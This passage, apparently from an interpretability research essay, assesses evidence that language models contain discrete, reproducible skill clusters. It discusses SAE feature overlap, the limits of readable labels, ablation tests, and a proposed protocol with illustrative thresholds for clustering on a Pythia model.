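| Many features of small SAEs return in all larger ones | About 70 percent of features in SAEs with about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | Pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent of their features |
| Large enough SAEs contain both general and specific features | In three hierarchies, including geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

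In some cases, a general feature became harder to recover as the SAE grew, then returned at larger sizes. This is surprising if splitting only produces finer features. It also seems to conflict with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never contains both a parent and its child, but the objective in Dorrell's theory penalizes the total activity of the features, while the one in Peng and colleagues' theory limits how many can be active at once.

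These results are stronger evidence for reproducible features than agreement between seeds alone, because the SAEs differ in size or training text. Principal component analysis usually shared none of its directions between datasets, and never more than 15 percent, so SAEs are less sensitive to the data than that method. The comparison doesn't show how many features SAEs would share on data without atomic features. The models in this study also represent whole texts instead of predicting tokens, so the results don't carry over directly to skill clusters.

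### Readable labels

Most clusters in the literature come with a short label, such as "months and seasons". Gordon and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write the labels and then reviewed them by hand. In most of the 30 randomly chosen clusters they examined, a single theme fitted more than 90 percent of the samples.

If people can describe the clusters, that shows only that the clusters aren't random collections of text. Any method that groups similar samples will produce groups that people can describe, even if it divides a continuum at arbitrary points. For example, if we split a uniform interval in half, we could accurately label the halves "small numbers" and "large numbers". The clusters in the tree built from Qwen's activations were also easy to recognize, but the algorithm would have returned a tree for any data.

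A readable label also doesn't guarantee that a cluster will reappear with another seed, as the SAE feature for Supreme Court citations showed. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs have better descriptions on average, so readability is some evidence of reproducibility, but it can't establish that an individual feature is reproducible.

Labels would be better evidence if they had to distinguish a cluster's members from other samples. One person could write a label from half of a cluster's samples, and another could use it to pick the remaining members from a set in which every sample has the same correct token. A label such as "the token 'will' in diverse contexts" would fail because it fits every sample in the set, while "opening parenthesis in a function call" could succeed. The test could also include clusters from a null model, without telling either person which they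 are, to measure how often people find a convincing theme where there is none.

### Disabling part of the model

To test whether clusters are causally distinct, researchers would have to disable the parameters behind each one and compare the harm. Of the tests described so far, only planted skills come this close to the claim that the model itself contains the groups, and those don't apply to an existing model. A researcher could proceed in four steps:

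1. Use half of a cluster's samples to find the parameters that matter most for predicting them.
2. Set these parameters to zero, or replace their outputs with an average value.
3. Measure the change in loss on the other half of the cluster and on every other cluster.
4. Repeat this for all clusters, which gives a table with a row for each disabled part and a column for each cluster.

In the ideal case, only the diagonal of the table has large values. In a made-up example, disabling the parameters for number sequences might raise the loss by 2 nats on number sequences and by 0.1 on everything else. If it raised the loss by 2 nats everywhere, the parameters would be important to the model in general, and the test would provide no evidence about the cluster.

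Even a clear diagonal needs a control, because the researcher chose the parameters for their importance to those samples. Any group of similar samples, even half of a real skill, might show some selective harm. The researcher should repeat the test with groups that have the same correct tokens and similar gradients but cross the cluster boundaries. The clusters pass only if the harm follows the cluster boundaries more closely than it follows the boundaries of the control groups.

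Uneven harm within a cluster can also show that it merges two skills. In the cluster of "to" before verbs, for example, disabling one of the two mechanisms should harm the model's predictions on some samples much more than on others.

When skills share parts, disabling one part can harm several clusters, so requiring the harm to stay in one cluster is too strict. In the 32 combined parity tasks, disabling the private parity should harm one task, but disabling the shared parity should harm all of them. Researchers should therefore state in advance which other clusters they expect to be harmed. Nobody appears to have published a table of these predictions for a full set of skill clusters. A small effect is also inconclusive, because another part of the network may take over from the disabled one.

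### A protocol with thresholds set in advance

These tests can be run in one study of QDG on the smallest Pythia model. All the thresholds below are invented for illustration. The researcher should set the actual thresholds before seeing the results, because with this many scores, some will look good by chance.

1. Select 10,000 samples that every model in the comparison predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats. Run QDG with the original settings and 400 clusters, and set aside further samples for testing.
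2. Run the same procedure on the parity problem with one subtask per sample, on the version with shared subtasks, and on null data that keep the correct tokens. If the ARI with the planted subtasks is below 0.8, stop, because the procedure can't find discrete skills even where they exist.
3. Change one choice at a time, as in the table, and return to the original settings before changing the next. Calculate agreement separately for each correct token and average the results, so that sorting by token doesn't raise the score. Calculate the same scores on the null data.
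4. For each original cluster, find the most similar cluster in every new run. Keep the original if, in at least 80 percent of the runs, the two share at least half of all the samples in either.
5. Disable the parameters behind each remaining cluster and behind control groups with the same tokens. Count the cluster as causally distinct if the loss on its held-out samples rises at least three times as much as on the controls.

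| Choice to change | New settings | Invented threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting centers | 100 restarts | ARI of at least 0.8 |
| Samples | Two separate halves | Prediction strength of at least 0.8 for half of the clusters |
| Number of clusters | 200 and 800 | Containment at least 0.2 above the null data |
| Similarity measure | Negative cosines set to zero | ARI of at least 0.5 |
| Parameters | Each of the twelve blocks left out in turn | ARI of at least 0.5 |
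| Training seed | Nine retrained models | ARI at least 0.2 above the null data |
| Model size | The next larger Pythia model | ARI at most 0.1 below that between training seeds |

Changing one choice at a time shows which choice causes a difference, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. For example, the similarity measure might matter little with 400 clusters but a great deal with 800. A few runs that change two choices together would reveal the largest of these effects.

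A low score in one row wouldn't be evidence against discrete skills. If the clusters stay the same under every change except a new training seed, the skills may be real but differ between models. If only the finest clusters disappear, 800 clusters may be too many. Samples that need several skills can also switch clusters even when no skill has changed.

Three findings together would count against discrete skills. The first is that the procedure recovers the planted skills, including the shared ones. The second is that agreement within each token is no higher on the language model than on the null data. The third is that disabling part of the language model harms individual samples by amounts that range continuously from none to severe, although the same measurement on the parity tasks shows a clear gap between samples that need the disabled part and samples that don't. The fact that some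 samples need several skills couldn't easily explain the third finding, because under the discrete-skill hypothesis each sample still either needs a given skill or doesn't.
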